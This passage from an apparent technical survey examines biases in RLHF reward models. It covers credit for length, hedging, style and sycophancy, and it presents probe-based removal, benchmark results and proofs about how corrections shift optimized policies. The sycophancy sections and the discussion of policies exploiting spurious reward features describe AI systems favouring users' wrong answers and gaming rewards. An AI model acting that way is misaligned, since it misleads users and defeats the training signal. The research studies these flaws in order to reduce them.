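A reward model with zero excess over human voters will still have a fault if the voters' choices had it. In Chatbot Arena, for example, the feature for refusals often marked pairs in which one response properly refused a harmful request and the other complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the human labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and the model's other abilities did not measurably decline.

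The penalty for sustainability may reflect a reasonable preference. The researchers found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the prompts, so people had good reason to prefer answers that left it out. The same penalty would be a fault on prompts about environmental policy.

### Whether people reward style too much

Comparing people's judgments with a more careful assessment can show whether those judgments are biased. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) made this comparison for assertiveness in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They first asked one group of crowdworkers to rate 900 responses for quality and another group to mark ten types of error. They then estimated how each type of error affected the quality rating, using lasso regression, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights and sets some to exactly zero. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual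 errors lowered it much less, even though they may matter more to users.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made language models write more or less assertively. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality (0.68), which could mean that people reward assertiveness or that they perceive good answers as more assertive. The error labels are clearer evidence that people's judgments of truth depended partly on tone. The researchers checked a subset of the responses themselves and found that crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive responses. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

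The evidence for length is less direct. *Patterning in Practice* cites figures from *A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal and colleagues, showing that people chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets, while reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. This suggests that reward models rely on length too much by the human standard. It does not show whether people themselves favor length too much, because longer responses may contain more useful information.

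There is some reason to suspect that they do. The annotators for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* had instructions about length and did not significantly favor longer summaries, so the human coefficient seems to depend on the instructions as well as the responses. Longer answers also give more chances for mistakes. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious responses contained fewer factual errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Settling the question for length would require an experiment like theirs, in which careful judges assess whether the extra text helps.

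### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for a human standard by setting style against correctness. Its 1,327 prompts cover general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, and GPT-4o produced three versions of each response: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting. For general-knowledge prompts, the short version of the correct answer averaged 40 tokens and the formatted version 423.

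Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the three *Easy* comparisons, the same style as the incorrect one in the three *Normal* comparisons, and the less elaborate style in the three *Hard* comparisons. Across all nine, style is unrelated to correctness. The correctness standard therefore has a coefficient of zero for style, so any systematic credit for style is excess.

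A small difference in scores can cause an error. For example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" incorrectly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the incorrect sentence.

In 2024, the reward model with the highest average accuracy scored 89.0% on Easy comparisons, 74.7% on Normal ones and 46.6% on Hard ones. Newer models score much higher. *Patterning in Practice* reproduces results for a model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which was trained on a much larger preference dataset and scored 97.6% on Easy, 96.9% on Normal and 93.5% on Hard.

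A reward model can have a small gap between Easy and Hard accuracy because it relies little on style or because it recognizes correct answers well, so the gap does not directly measure how much credit the model gives for style. Suppose that correct answers score 1 point higher on average when styles match, that this lead is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the more elaborate style adds 1 point. Accuracy is then 98% on Easy, 84% on Normal and 50% on Hard. If the average lead is 2 points instead, the figures are nearly 100%, 98% and 84%. The gap is about two thirds smaller, although the credit for style is the same.

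RM-Bench also depends on correctness being the right standard. GPT-4o made the short versions by summarizing the detailed ones, so the short versions contain less information. A person might reasonably prefer a detailed answer with one small error to a very brief correct one, and the benchmark would count that preference as a mistake.

### Correcting for length alone

*Patterning in Practice* includes a test of what happens when a correction treats all credit for length as a fault. The researchers trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, then estimated how each training pair affected its losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They used these estimates to reweight the pairs and retrained the model. Averaged over five runs, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0.

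The new weights tended to be lower for pairs in which the chosen response was longer (correlation −0.228). To see whether length alone could explain the improvement, the researchers retrained the reward model once, using weights based only on the difference in word count.

| Accuracy | Original | Length-only weights | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 46.3% | −41.3 |
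| Normal | 70.0% | 66.7% | −3.3 |
| Hard | 42.0% | 72.0% | +30.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 74.0% | 64.6% | −9.4 |

A successful correction should lose some accuracy on Easy comparisons, because the original model got many of them right with the help of style. If a correction removed all reliance on style and changed nothing else, accuracy on all three sets would be about 70%, which is about 18 points lower on Easy and 28 points higher on Hard. The length-only version's Easy accuracy fell 24 points further than that. Its Hard accuracy is also well above its Easy accuracy, so it now penalizes elaborate answers too much instead of giving them too much credit.

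The weights help explain this. They started at 0.97 and fell by about 2.5 for each standard deviation by which the chosen response's length advantage exceeded the average. When a weight was negative, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses. A pair 0.8 standard deviations above the average would get a weight of about −1, so training would push the reward model to prefer the originally rejected response. Pairs more than one standard deviation from the average kept their normal weight. The researchers did not tune the strength of this correction and note that a milder version might work better, so the result does not show that every correction based on length would fail.

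Their main method also did badly where the more useful responses were also longer. Some RM-Bench prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response answers the question, while the incorrect one is often a short refusal. On the Easy comparisons for these prompts, the method reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2%.

The researchers traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. The longer response was usually better because it answered a harmless question, so reducing the pairs' weight had removed evidence that the reward model needed. Restoring their normal weight raised accuracy to 83.0% and left the overall gain on Hard comparisons about the same.

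## Linear probes on a reward model's activations

A *linear probe* predicts a feature, such as whether a response hedges, from a reward model's activations. A reliance coefficient comes from predicting the reward from the features, and it uses only the model's scores. Both methods can involve a regression, but fitting a probe does not involve the reward, so even an accurate probe for hedging does not show that hedging affects the score.

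### Two kinds of probe

Let $h$ be the vector of activations in the reward model's last layer, usually a few thousand numbers per response. The analyst collects these vectors for responses that have the feature and for responses that do not. A *difference-of-means* probe subtracts the average vector of the second group from that of the first and scales the result to length 1:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_+ - \bar h_-}{\lVert \bar h_+ - \bar h_- \rVert}.$$

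The dot product $p \cdot h$ is then the probe's reading for a response. A *logistic* probe instead uses logistic regression to find the weights on the activations that best predict which group a response belongs to.

The two probes can point in different directions when the activations also vary for other reasons. Suppose that only two activations matter, and that hedging $H$ and length $L$, which are unrelated here, affect them as follows:

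$$h = H\,(1, 0) + L\,(1, 1).$$

The first activation equals $H + L$ and the second equals $L$, where $H$ is hedging and $L$ is length. The difference-of-means direction for hedging is $(1, 0)$, because the two groups have the same average length. This direction gives a noisy measure of hedging, since the first activation also varies with length. A logistic probe does better with the direction $(1, -1)$, which subtracts the second activation from the first and leaves exactly $H$.

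Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain this as the difference between how a feature changes the activations and how best to detect it. Controlling a model's use of a feature generally requires the direction in which the activations change. They tested this on an image classifier whose training photos always showed land birds on land and water birds on water, penalizing the classifier for using the background. Its accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background was about 90% with the difference-of-means direction and about 80% with the logistic one.

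### Readable does not mean used

A probe may succeed because it has memorized the labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this by giving every word in a vocabulary a random part of speech and training probes to predict it. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A more flexible probe, with a hidden layer, reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between real and random accuracy, which the paper calls *selectivity*, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one, so the flexible probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about the activations.

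Memorization is easier to rule out when a probe classifies whole responses rather than words, because responses rarely repeat. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can fit almost any labeling of 500 responses perfectly, but training on random labels doesn't help it predict the labels of new responses. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on labels shuffled between sequences did no better than the baseline.

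Even a probe that works on new data does not show that the model uses the feature. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For one of the models trained on this data, a probe still identified the tense of other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

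Most of this information came from word representations that the models had inherited from earlier training. In a related comparison, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when the researchers started from random representations instead. Reward models also usually start from pretrained language models, so a probe for length or hedging might work well even before the reward model has been trained on any human preferences.

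*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed deleting a property from a model's activations and measuring how the model's behavior changes. In experiments on the language model BERT, a probe's accuracy for a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task.

### Deleting a direction

For a reward model, the effect of a deletion is easy to calculate if the score is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations,

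$$r = w \cdot h + b.$$

*Probe removal* deletes the component of $h$ that lies along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

Inserting $h'$ into the formula for the score gives

$$r' = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h).$$

Removal subtracts the probe's reading times $w \cdot p$ from the score, where $w \cdot p$ is the change in score per unit of that reading. If a hedged answer has a reading of 3, a direct one has a reading of 0, and $w \cdot p = -0.5$, then removal raises the hedged answer's score by 1.5 points and leaves the direct one's unchanged. If $w \cdot p = 0$, removal changes no scores, even if the probe detects hedging accurately.

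A reward model can still rely on a feature when the result for one direction is zero. In the example with two activations, let $w = (1, 1)$, so that the reward is $H + 2L$. The logistic direction $(1, -1)$ detects hedging perfectly, but its dot product with $w$ is zero, so removing it does not change the reward. One more unit of hedging still adds a point, because hedging moves the activations in the direction $(1, 0)$, whose dot product with $w$ is 1.

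Removing $(1, 0)$ eliminates the credit for hedging, but it also removes half the credit for length, because length affects the first activation too. The reward becomes $L$ instead of $2L$. *LEACE* (2023) gives a more precise method, which moves the activations along the difference-of-means direction only by the amount that a probe adjusted for other variation attributes to the feature. In the example, this makes both activations $L$, so the reward is $2L$.

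### A test that always succeeds

An analyst might check a removal by comparing the average rewards of hedged and direct responses. If these are the responses used to build a difference-of-means probe, the averages will always be equal. Let $\Delta = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-$ be the difference between the groups' average activations. Since $p$ points along $\Delta$, the difference after removal is

$$\Delta - (p \cdot \Delta)\,p = \Delta - \lVert\Delta\rVert\,p = 0,$$

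so the difference in average reward, $w$ times this vector, is also zero. The same would happen if the analyst had divided the responses into two groups by tossing a coin. The check can reveal a programming error, but it can't show that the direction represents hedging.

Equal averages on new responses are better evidence, but the reward model can still prefer one version. Suppose it scores the direct version one point higher in 90% of pairs and the hedged version nine points higher in the other 10%. The average difference is zero, but best-of-N selection between the two versions would usually choose the direct one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes more generally that equal group averages do not prevent a linear score from ranking one group above the other. Useful tests therefore count how often each version scores higher, on new questions and preferably with different wording.

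### Length and hedging in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested difference-of-means removal on the five reward models described earlier. They computed the length direction from pairs of correct solutions to the same school math problem, one concise and one rewritten to be wordy. The table shows how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one of ordinary length.

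| | Concise: original | Concise: after removal | Wordy: original | Wordy: after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it strongly favored wordy ones. Its 83.7% accuracy came almost entirely from length, so the fall to 46.6% is what a successful correction should produce. The four newer models favored short answers instead. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can overcorrect.

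Removing the shared direction closed most of the gap between concise and wordy solutions for three of the newer models. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap shrank only from 7.5 to 5.5 points, and the improvement on wordy solutions was not statistically significant. The shared direction may describe the average effect of wordiness on this model's activations but miss much of the variation between problems.

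For hedging, the researchers compared the same answers with and without their fixed hedging phrase. They built directions from questions in four datasets, using 500 questions for most of them, and tested removing the directions on other questions. Before removal, hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6 points on average, ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. After removal, the largest remaining penalty was 1.8 points, and two models did slightly better when the correct answer was hedged.

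Fein and colleagues also wanted a hedged wrong answer to score higher than a direct wrong one. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 2.4% of the time before removal and 47.1% of the time after.

The remaining preference depended on whether the reward model had answered the question correctly. Before removal, this had made little difference to how often Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer on PlausibleQA, a dataset with believable wrong answers. After the probe's direction was removed, the model preferred the direct version on 74.3% of the questions it had answered correctly and 23.1% of the others. Removing a single direction can leave such a difference because hedging changes the activations differently from question to question, and the probe captures only the average change.

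Selection may explain part of what looks like good judgment here. The reward model got these questions wrong because it scored the direct correct answer too low compared with the wrong ones. If that score was low partly by chance, the hedged version would often score higher, even if the reward model did not usefully represent its own uncertainty.

Full removal can also delete useful information. In another test, the researchers added a low, medium or high confidence rating to correct answers and checked whether each reward model favored higher ratings on questions it could answer. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation between the preferred rating and the model's accuracy fell from 0.350 to 0.129 after they fully removed the confidence directions, but was 0.353 when they removed only half of each component. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full removal raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386. How much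 to remove therefore depends on the reward model, and choosing the amount requires separate test data.

### Results on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 is a better test of whether directions found on mathematics solutions and short answers capture length and hedging in general, because its prompts are varied.

Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy across the five models only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing the hedging direction left it at 70.1%. The researchers examined 257 pairs in which removing the hedging direction had changed the preferred response. GPT-5.1 rated each response from 1 to 10 for how much uncertainty it expressed. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40. The hedging direction therefore seems to represent more than the single phrase the researchers had used to find it.

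But the direction also contained much more than hedging. For one of the Skywork models, removing it reduced the average score difference between good and bad responses from 20.22 points to 5.23, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points. By the removal formula, about three quarters of the difference must have come from this direction. Most rankings stayed the same, but in reinforcement learning the smaller differences would have roughly the same effect as a fourfold increase in β.

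The length results seem to contradict those on mathematics. For DeBERTa, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067, which is an improvement if the aim is no correlation. For the newer models, the correlations were already positive, and removal increased them slightly. The correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B rose from 0.369 to 0.441, although it had penalized wordy mathematics solutions most heavily.

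Fein and colleagues interpret the increases as correcting the newer models' bias against length. This fits the mathematics results, where removal raised the scores of wordy solutions. But someone who measured reliance by regressing the RewardBench 2 scores on length would probably conclude that removal had made the bias worse.

### When a probe and a coefficient should agree

If the reward is a weighted sum of the activations, a reliance coefficient also corresponds to a direction. Regress each activation on the feature set, with an intercept, and collect the coefficients of feature $i$ in a vector $v_i$. This vector describes how the activations change with the feature, adjusted for the others. Because regression coefficients are linear in the outcome, the feature's reliance coefficient is

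$$g_i = w \cdot v_i.$$

For a single yes-or-no feature, $v_i$ is the difference between the two groups' average activations. The coefficient is therefore

$$g = w \cdot \Delta = \lVert\Delta\rVert\,(w \cdot p),$$

where $p$ is the difference-of-means direction. If the probe and the regression use the same responses, the coefficient and $w \cdot p$ must have the same sign, and if one is zero, so is the other.

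The corresponding corrections can also agree. *LEACE* includes a version for when the feature values are known for every response. It regresses the activations on the features and subtracts the predictions, apart from the average. With centered features, this lowers the reward by $\sum_i g_i\phi_i$, the same amount as subtracting each feature times its reliance coefficient, so in this case editing the activations has no advantage over adjusting the scores.

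Disagreement can arise when a probe leaves out other features. Suppose that hedging and length in the example with two activations both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Regressing the activations on hedging alone gives the direction $(1, 0) + 0.5\,(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5)$, whose dot product with $w = (1, 1)$ is 2. If length is also in the feature set, the coefficient of hedging is 1. The larger number includes part of length's effect, by the same omitted-variable formula as before. Using pairs that differ only in a hedging phrase largely avoids this problem, but comparing naturally hedged responses with direct ones does not.

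A probe and a coefficient can also give different results because they are computed from different responses. AllenAI-Llama-8B's length direction came from padded mathematics solutions, while its positive correlation between score and length came from the existing responses in RewardBench 2.

The coefficient and $w \cdot p$ can agree and both be wrong. For example, the reward that peaks at 300 tokens rises with length and then falls. When the rise and fall cancel, both measures can be zero even though the reward depends on length.

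### Why removal failed for sycophancy

Fein and colleagues added a user's guess to each question, such as "I think the answer is Paris". On questions that a reward model had answered correctly without a guess, it favored the user's wrong guess between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time.

The direction for sycophancy came from comparing answers that agreed with the guess to answers that did not. Removing it often reduced agreement with wrong guesses, but it also made reward models less responsive to correct ones. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong guesses fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. On questions it had originally got wrong, the rate at which a correct guess led it to the right answer fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with wrong guesses more often after the removal (88.7%, up from 75.6%), and correct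 guesses fixed its errors much less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

A direction for agreement cannot distinguish a user who is right from one who is wrong. That requires something like an interaction between agreement and correctness, so the researchers checked whether the activations separated agreement with wrong guesses from agreement with right ones. They measured separation as the probability that a logistic probe ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other, where 0.5 means no separation. They then removed the probe's direction from the activations and fitted a new probe. The table gives the range over the five reward models.

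| Groups to separate | First probe | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wordy and concise solutions | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Positions of the answer in a list | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with wrong and right guesses | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Writing styles of language models | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position *low-complexity* biases, which a linear correction can reduce, and sycophancy and style *high-complexity* biases, which resist it. The first group was generally easier to separate, although removal did not reduce position bias in every model. The last column supports the division less clearly, because removing one direction made styles almost as hard to separate as hedging but left length fairly easy to detect in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The table also reports only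 how well a probe can detect each feature, not whether the feature affects the score. The categories are therefore more useful as a record of which corrections worked than as an explanation of why they worked.

The evidence for a style bias is also harder to interpret. The researchers measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under a panel of others. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. This could be a bias toward that model's style, but such text may also tend to be better.

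The idea of using a probe against sycophancy is older. In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman proposed a penalty based on a linear probe for sycophancy. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the probe's reading and the reward is linear in the same activations, the new reward is

$$r - \lambda\,(p \cdot h) = (w - \lambda p) \cdot h + b.$$

Setting $\lambda = w \cdot p$ gives the same scores as probe removal, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the reward model penalize whatever the probe detects. The penalty can therefore reduce agreement more than removal does, but it has the same difficulty with users who are right, unless the probe can distinguish them from users who are wrong.

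### ArmoRM's labeled heads

Some reward models are built with labeled directions. ArmoRM, one of the models that Reber and colleagues tested with rewrites, computes 19 scores from its last layer, with labels such as "helpfulness", "safety" and "verbosity". A small network sets the weight of each score in the final reward based on the prompt. In principle, an auditor could measure verbosity's contribution to the reward directly, if the labels are accurate.

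Tests of the labels give very different results on different data. Only the readability score reliably favored the responses people had chosen on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, while 17 of the 19 scores did so on the more structured pairs in RewardBench. The verbosity score favored the chosen response in 39% of the HH-RLHF pairs. The verbosity label could still be correct, because people may have preferred the less wordy response.

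A better test uses pairs of responses that people rated very differently for verbosity but similarly for four other qualities. The wordier response had the higher verbosity score in 95% of 200 such pairs. The label is therefore reasonably accurate on those pairs, but this does not show how much verbosity affects the final reward.

Linear probes predicted from the activations whether each score was above its median, with accuracies between 74% and 92%. This adds little, because each score is already a weighted sum of those activations, and high accuracy would be expected whatever the labels were. A linear probe with access to all the activations could recover each score exactly. The accuracies were below 100% because the analysis had first compressed the activations to 50 numbers.

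The directions also do not show how independent the scores are, because scores read along perpendicular directions can still be correlated if the activations along them vary together. ArmoRM's 19 weight vectors are nearly perpendicular on average, but its helpfulness and correctness scores have a rank correlation of 0.94. Lowering the weight on one score may therefore have little effect if another score is high for much the same responses.

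### How a deleted feature can return

Fein and colleagues deleted directions after the reward model had finished training, while Fel and colleagues studied what happens when training continues after a deletion. Fel and colleagues did not use a separate reward model in their experiments, but the mechanism could apply to one.

In their simplest model, an encoder $W$ turns the input features $x$ into activations. A fixed projection $P$ deletes the direction that carries an unwanted feature, and a linear head $w$ makes a prediction from what remains. If the feature helped predict the training labels, its deletion causes errors that are correlated with it. Gradient descent then changes the part of the encoder that carries the feature, $W_u$, at the rate

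$$\dot W_u = -(Pw)\,E[\delta\,x_u],$$

where $x_u$ is the unwanted feature and $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. The vector $Pw$ is the part of the head's weights that the deletion leaves in place. The encoder therefore rebuilds the feature along a direction that the head still uses. In a simulation, the correlation between the feature and one of the remaining activations grew from 0.02 to 0.61.

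If the network rebuilds the feature, a new linear probe can find it and the deletion can be repeated. In a small nonlinear network, however, Fel and colleagues found that frequent deletions led the network to rebuild the feature in a form that linear probes could barely detect. With 20 or more training steps between deletions, a linear probe could easily detect the rebuilt feature. With 10 or fewer, linear probes explained at most 1.4% of the feature's variance, while a nonlinear probe explained 99%. The network was still using the feature, since it reached an accuracy of 80% when the best possible accuracy without it was 65%.

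Penalizing a model for using a feature can work better than deleting the feature. Fel and colleagues trained the language model OLMo 3 7B on preference pairs and penalized it when its preferences depended on a direction for sycophancy. They measured sycophancy by how often the model abandoned its answer after a user objected. The penalty kept sycophancy close to its earlier level and preserved most of the gains on other benchmarks. The original probe's separation score for sycophancy fell slightly, from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted linear probe still detected sycophancy perfectly, so the model kept the information without learning to rely on it more.

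If a developer deletes a reward model's length direction and then trains it further on comparisons in which people tend to choose longer answers, the model could rebuild its representation of length in the same way. The original probe might fail to detect it, even though the model still rewarded length. A reliance coefficient could reveal this without a new probe, because it depends on the scores and not on which activations encode length.

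## What a coefficient near zero certifies once a model is optimized

A developer who finds that a reward model gives too much credit for length can subtract that credit from every score and run the regression again. The new coefficient for length will be zero. This confirms that the subtraction worked on the audited responses, but it provides very little evidence about how a language model will behave after training on the corrected scores.

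### A check that always passes

The correction subtracts the feature multiplied by its own reliance coefficient:

$$r' = r - g_i\phi_i.$$

Regression coefficients are linear in the outcome, so the coefficients of $r'$ are those of $r$ minus $g_i$ times those of $\phi_i$. Regressing $\phi_i$ on a feature set that contains it gives a coefficient of 1 on $\phi_i$ and 0 on every other feature. The coefficient on $\phi_i$ therefore falls from $g_i$ to zero, and the others do not change. Lamparth and colleagues state this as a lemma about the audit distribution.

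In the running example, the coefficients were 0.6 for length and −0.2 for hedging. After the developer subtracts $0.6L$ from the reward, they are 0 and −0.2. They would be the same if the reward model had ignored length and rewarded only completeness, but the correction would then have introduced a penalty for length. Repeating the regression on new responses from the same source is slightly more informative, because it can show that the first estimate was imprecise.

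A coefficient of zero is also different from a correlation of zero. The covariance between length and the corrected reward is $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, because longer responses hedge more and hedging still lowers the score. A developer who wanted no correlation would subtract only $0.5L$, which would leave length with a coefficient of 0.1.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 labeled scores and a correction that targets the correlation instead. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, choosing the multiple that made the rank correlation with verbosity zero on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The final reward can still be correlated with verbosity, because ArmoRM weights and combines the scores after this adjustment.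 The developers tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, where it scored 89.0 overall, but did not train a language model against it. We can't tell from the benchmark score whether the adjustment would make a language model's answers shorter or better.

### Optimization changes the responses

Researchers call the language model being optimized the policy, and the responses it writes after optimization form the *policy-induced distribution*. A correction can have different effects on this distribution even when the audit results are the same.

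Suppose a reward model gives one point per unit of length $L$, stated confidence $C$ and quality $Q$, but only quality matters to the true reward:

$$r = L + C + Q, \qquad R = Q.$$

Suppose that length, confidence and quality are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 among the reference model's responses to a prompt. Suppose also that length has a correlation of 0.5 with confidence and 0.3 with quality, and that confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

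Optimally trading off reward against the KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the features are normally distributed and the reward is linear in them, the average of each feature rises by its covariance with the reward divided by β, while the variances and correlations stay the same. With β = 4, average confidence becomes $(0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.375$ and average quality becomes $(0.3 + 1)/4 = 0.325$.

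Subtracting the length term leaves $C + Q$. Average confidence and average quality are then both $1/4 = 0.25$. The correction has lowered confidence by 0.125 and the true reward by 0.075. Quality falls because the credit for length had been raising it indirectly, since longer responses were better on average.

If length instead has a correlation of −0.3 with quality, the same correction raises the true reward by 0.075.

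| Average after optimization | Correlation +0.3: original | Corrected | Correlation −0.3: original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Confidence | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Quality (true reward) | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.25 |

Because the reward is exactly linear, its coefficients on any set of responses are 1, 1 and 1 before the correction and 0, 1 and 1 after it. Two developers who audit this reward model on the same public benchmark will get identical results, even if the correction helps one of their language models and harms the other.

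Length also stays above its original average of 0 after the correction, because the policy moves toward more confident and better responses, which tend to be longer. Optimization can therefore change length even when the coefficient for length is zero.

If the corrected reward is nonlinear in length, optimization can make the length coefficient nonzero again. Suppose the reward contains the term $0.2L^2$, which gives length $L$ a coefficient of zero when average length is 0. If optimization raises the average to 0.5 and the features remain normally distributed, the coefficient becomes the term's average slope, $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$.

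### Classifying the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy optimized against the original reward with the one optimized against the corrected reward. They check whether the two policies differ in true reward and in the average of any spurious feature other than the one the correction targets.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
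| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They also define *audit-distribution sensitivity*, which means that a correction's outcome depends on which responses the developer used to estimate the coefficient, as in the quadratic simulation described earlier.

The definition of substitution counts any change in how much the policy exploits another feature, although the term suggests an increase. In the example with a correlation of +0.3, confidence fell along with length, and the outcome still meets the definition of harmful bias substitution. Confidence would have risen by 0.125 if its correlation with length had been −0.5, because the credit for length would have been holding it down. A negative correlation is plausible in real text, since hedges add words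 and lower the confidence an answer expresses. Reports of substitution should therefore give the direction of the change.

### Why an audit alone cannot settle the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that one correction can lead to four different outcomes while every audit result stays the same. Their proof varies only the reference model and keeps the audit distribution, the reward model, the correction, the true reward, the feature set and β fixed.

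The proof uses the reward $L + C + Q$ again, with an audit distribution in which the three features are uncorrelated. The table shows the results at β = 4 for four reference models that differ only in their correlations. Any positive correlation below 0.5 would work in place of 0.3.

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
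|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 | +0.125 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.125 | −0.075 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 | Overcorrection |

The audit does not use the reference model, so ranking accuracy, win rates on the audited responses, reliance coefficients and any combination of them are identical in all four cases. Knowing the true reward of every audited response would not distinguish the cases either. Benchmarks that score fixed sets of responses, such as RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, all have this limit, and adding harder pairs or more features does not remove it.

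The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how often the reference models developers use differ this much. An audit therefore cannot provide a guarantee, though it may still be useful as evidence.

It also requires the audited responses to come from somewhere other than the reference model. If they come from the reference model and the analyst knows β, weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives an estimate of the averages after optimization. This works best when optimization is weak (large β). In the example with correlations of 0.5 and 0.3, the reward has a variance of 4.6 among the reference model's responses. With β = 4, the weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted sample 75% of its size. With β = 1, this falls to about 1%, because a few high-scoring responses get nearly all the weight.

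### Measuring the optimized policies

A companion theorem shows that it is enough to also measure the average true reward and the average of each spurious feature other than the target, for both optimized policies. The proof is short because exactly these quantities define the outcome classes. The theorem is mainly useful for specifying what to measure.

A developer can use best-of-N selection or short reinforcement learning with the original reward, repeat it with the corrected reward, and compare the responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two reference models of different origins and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The comparison also works for direct preference optimization, because only the two finished language models are needed.

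Measured averages are almost never exactly equal, so a change counts as zero if it is within its margin of error. With many features, some will still appear to change by chance. These false alarms are tolerated so that fewer real cases of substitution go unnoticed. A small experiment has the opposite problem, because its margins are wide enough for a large change to count as zero.

The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows the true reward and has a complete list of spurious features. In practice, the analyst has to use a substitute for the true reward, such as accuracy on questions with known answers, and a feature missing from the list can change without anyone noticing. Averages can also hide changes, for example if half the answers become more confident and the other half less.

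*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes training a policy to test a reward model as expensive and noisy, with results that may depend on the training algorithm, the amount of computation and other settings. If the training data and the final evaluation both come from human approval, the same human errors can affect both. These problems are a good reason to audit the reward model first, since an audit only requires scoring existing text.

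### When the correction shrinks the scores

Subtracting a feature usually changes the variance of the scores, which affects how strongly the policy is optimized. In the example with correlations of 0.5 and 0.3, the correction reduces the variance of the reward among the reference model's responses from 4.6 to 2. With β still at 4, the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the reference model falls from 0.144 to 0.063.

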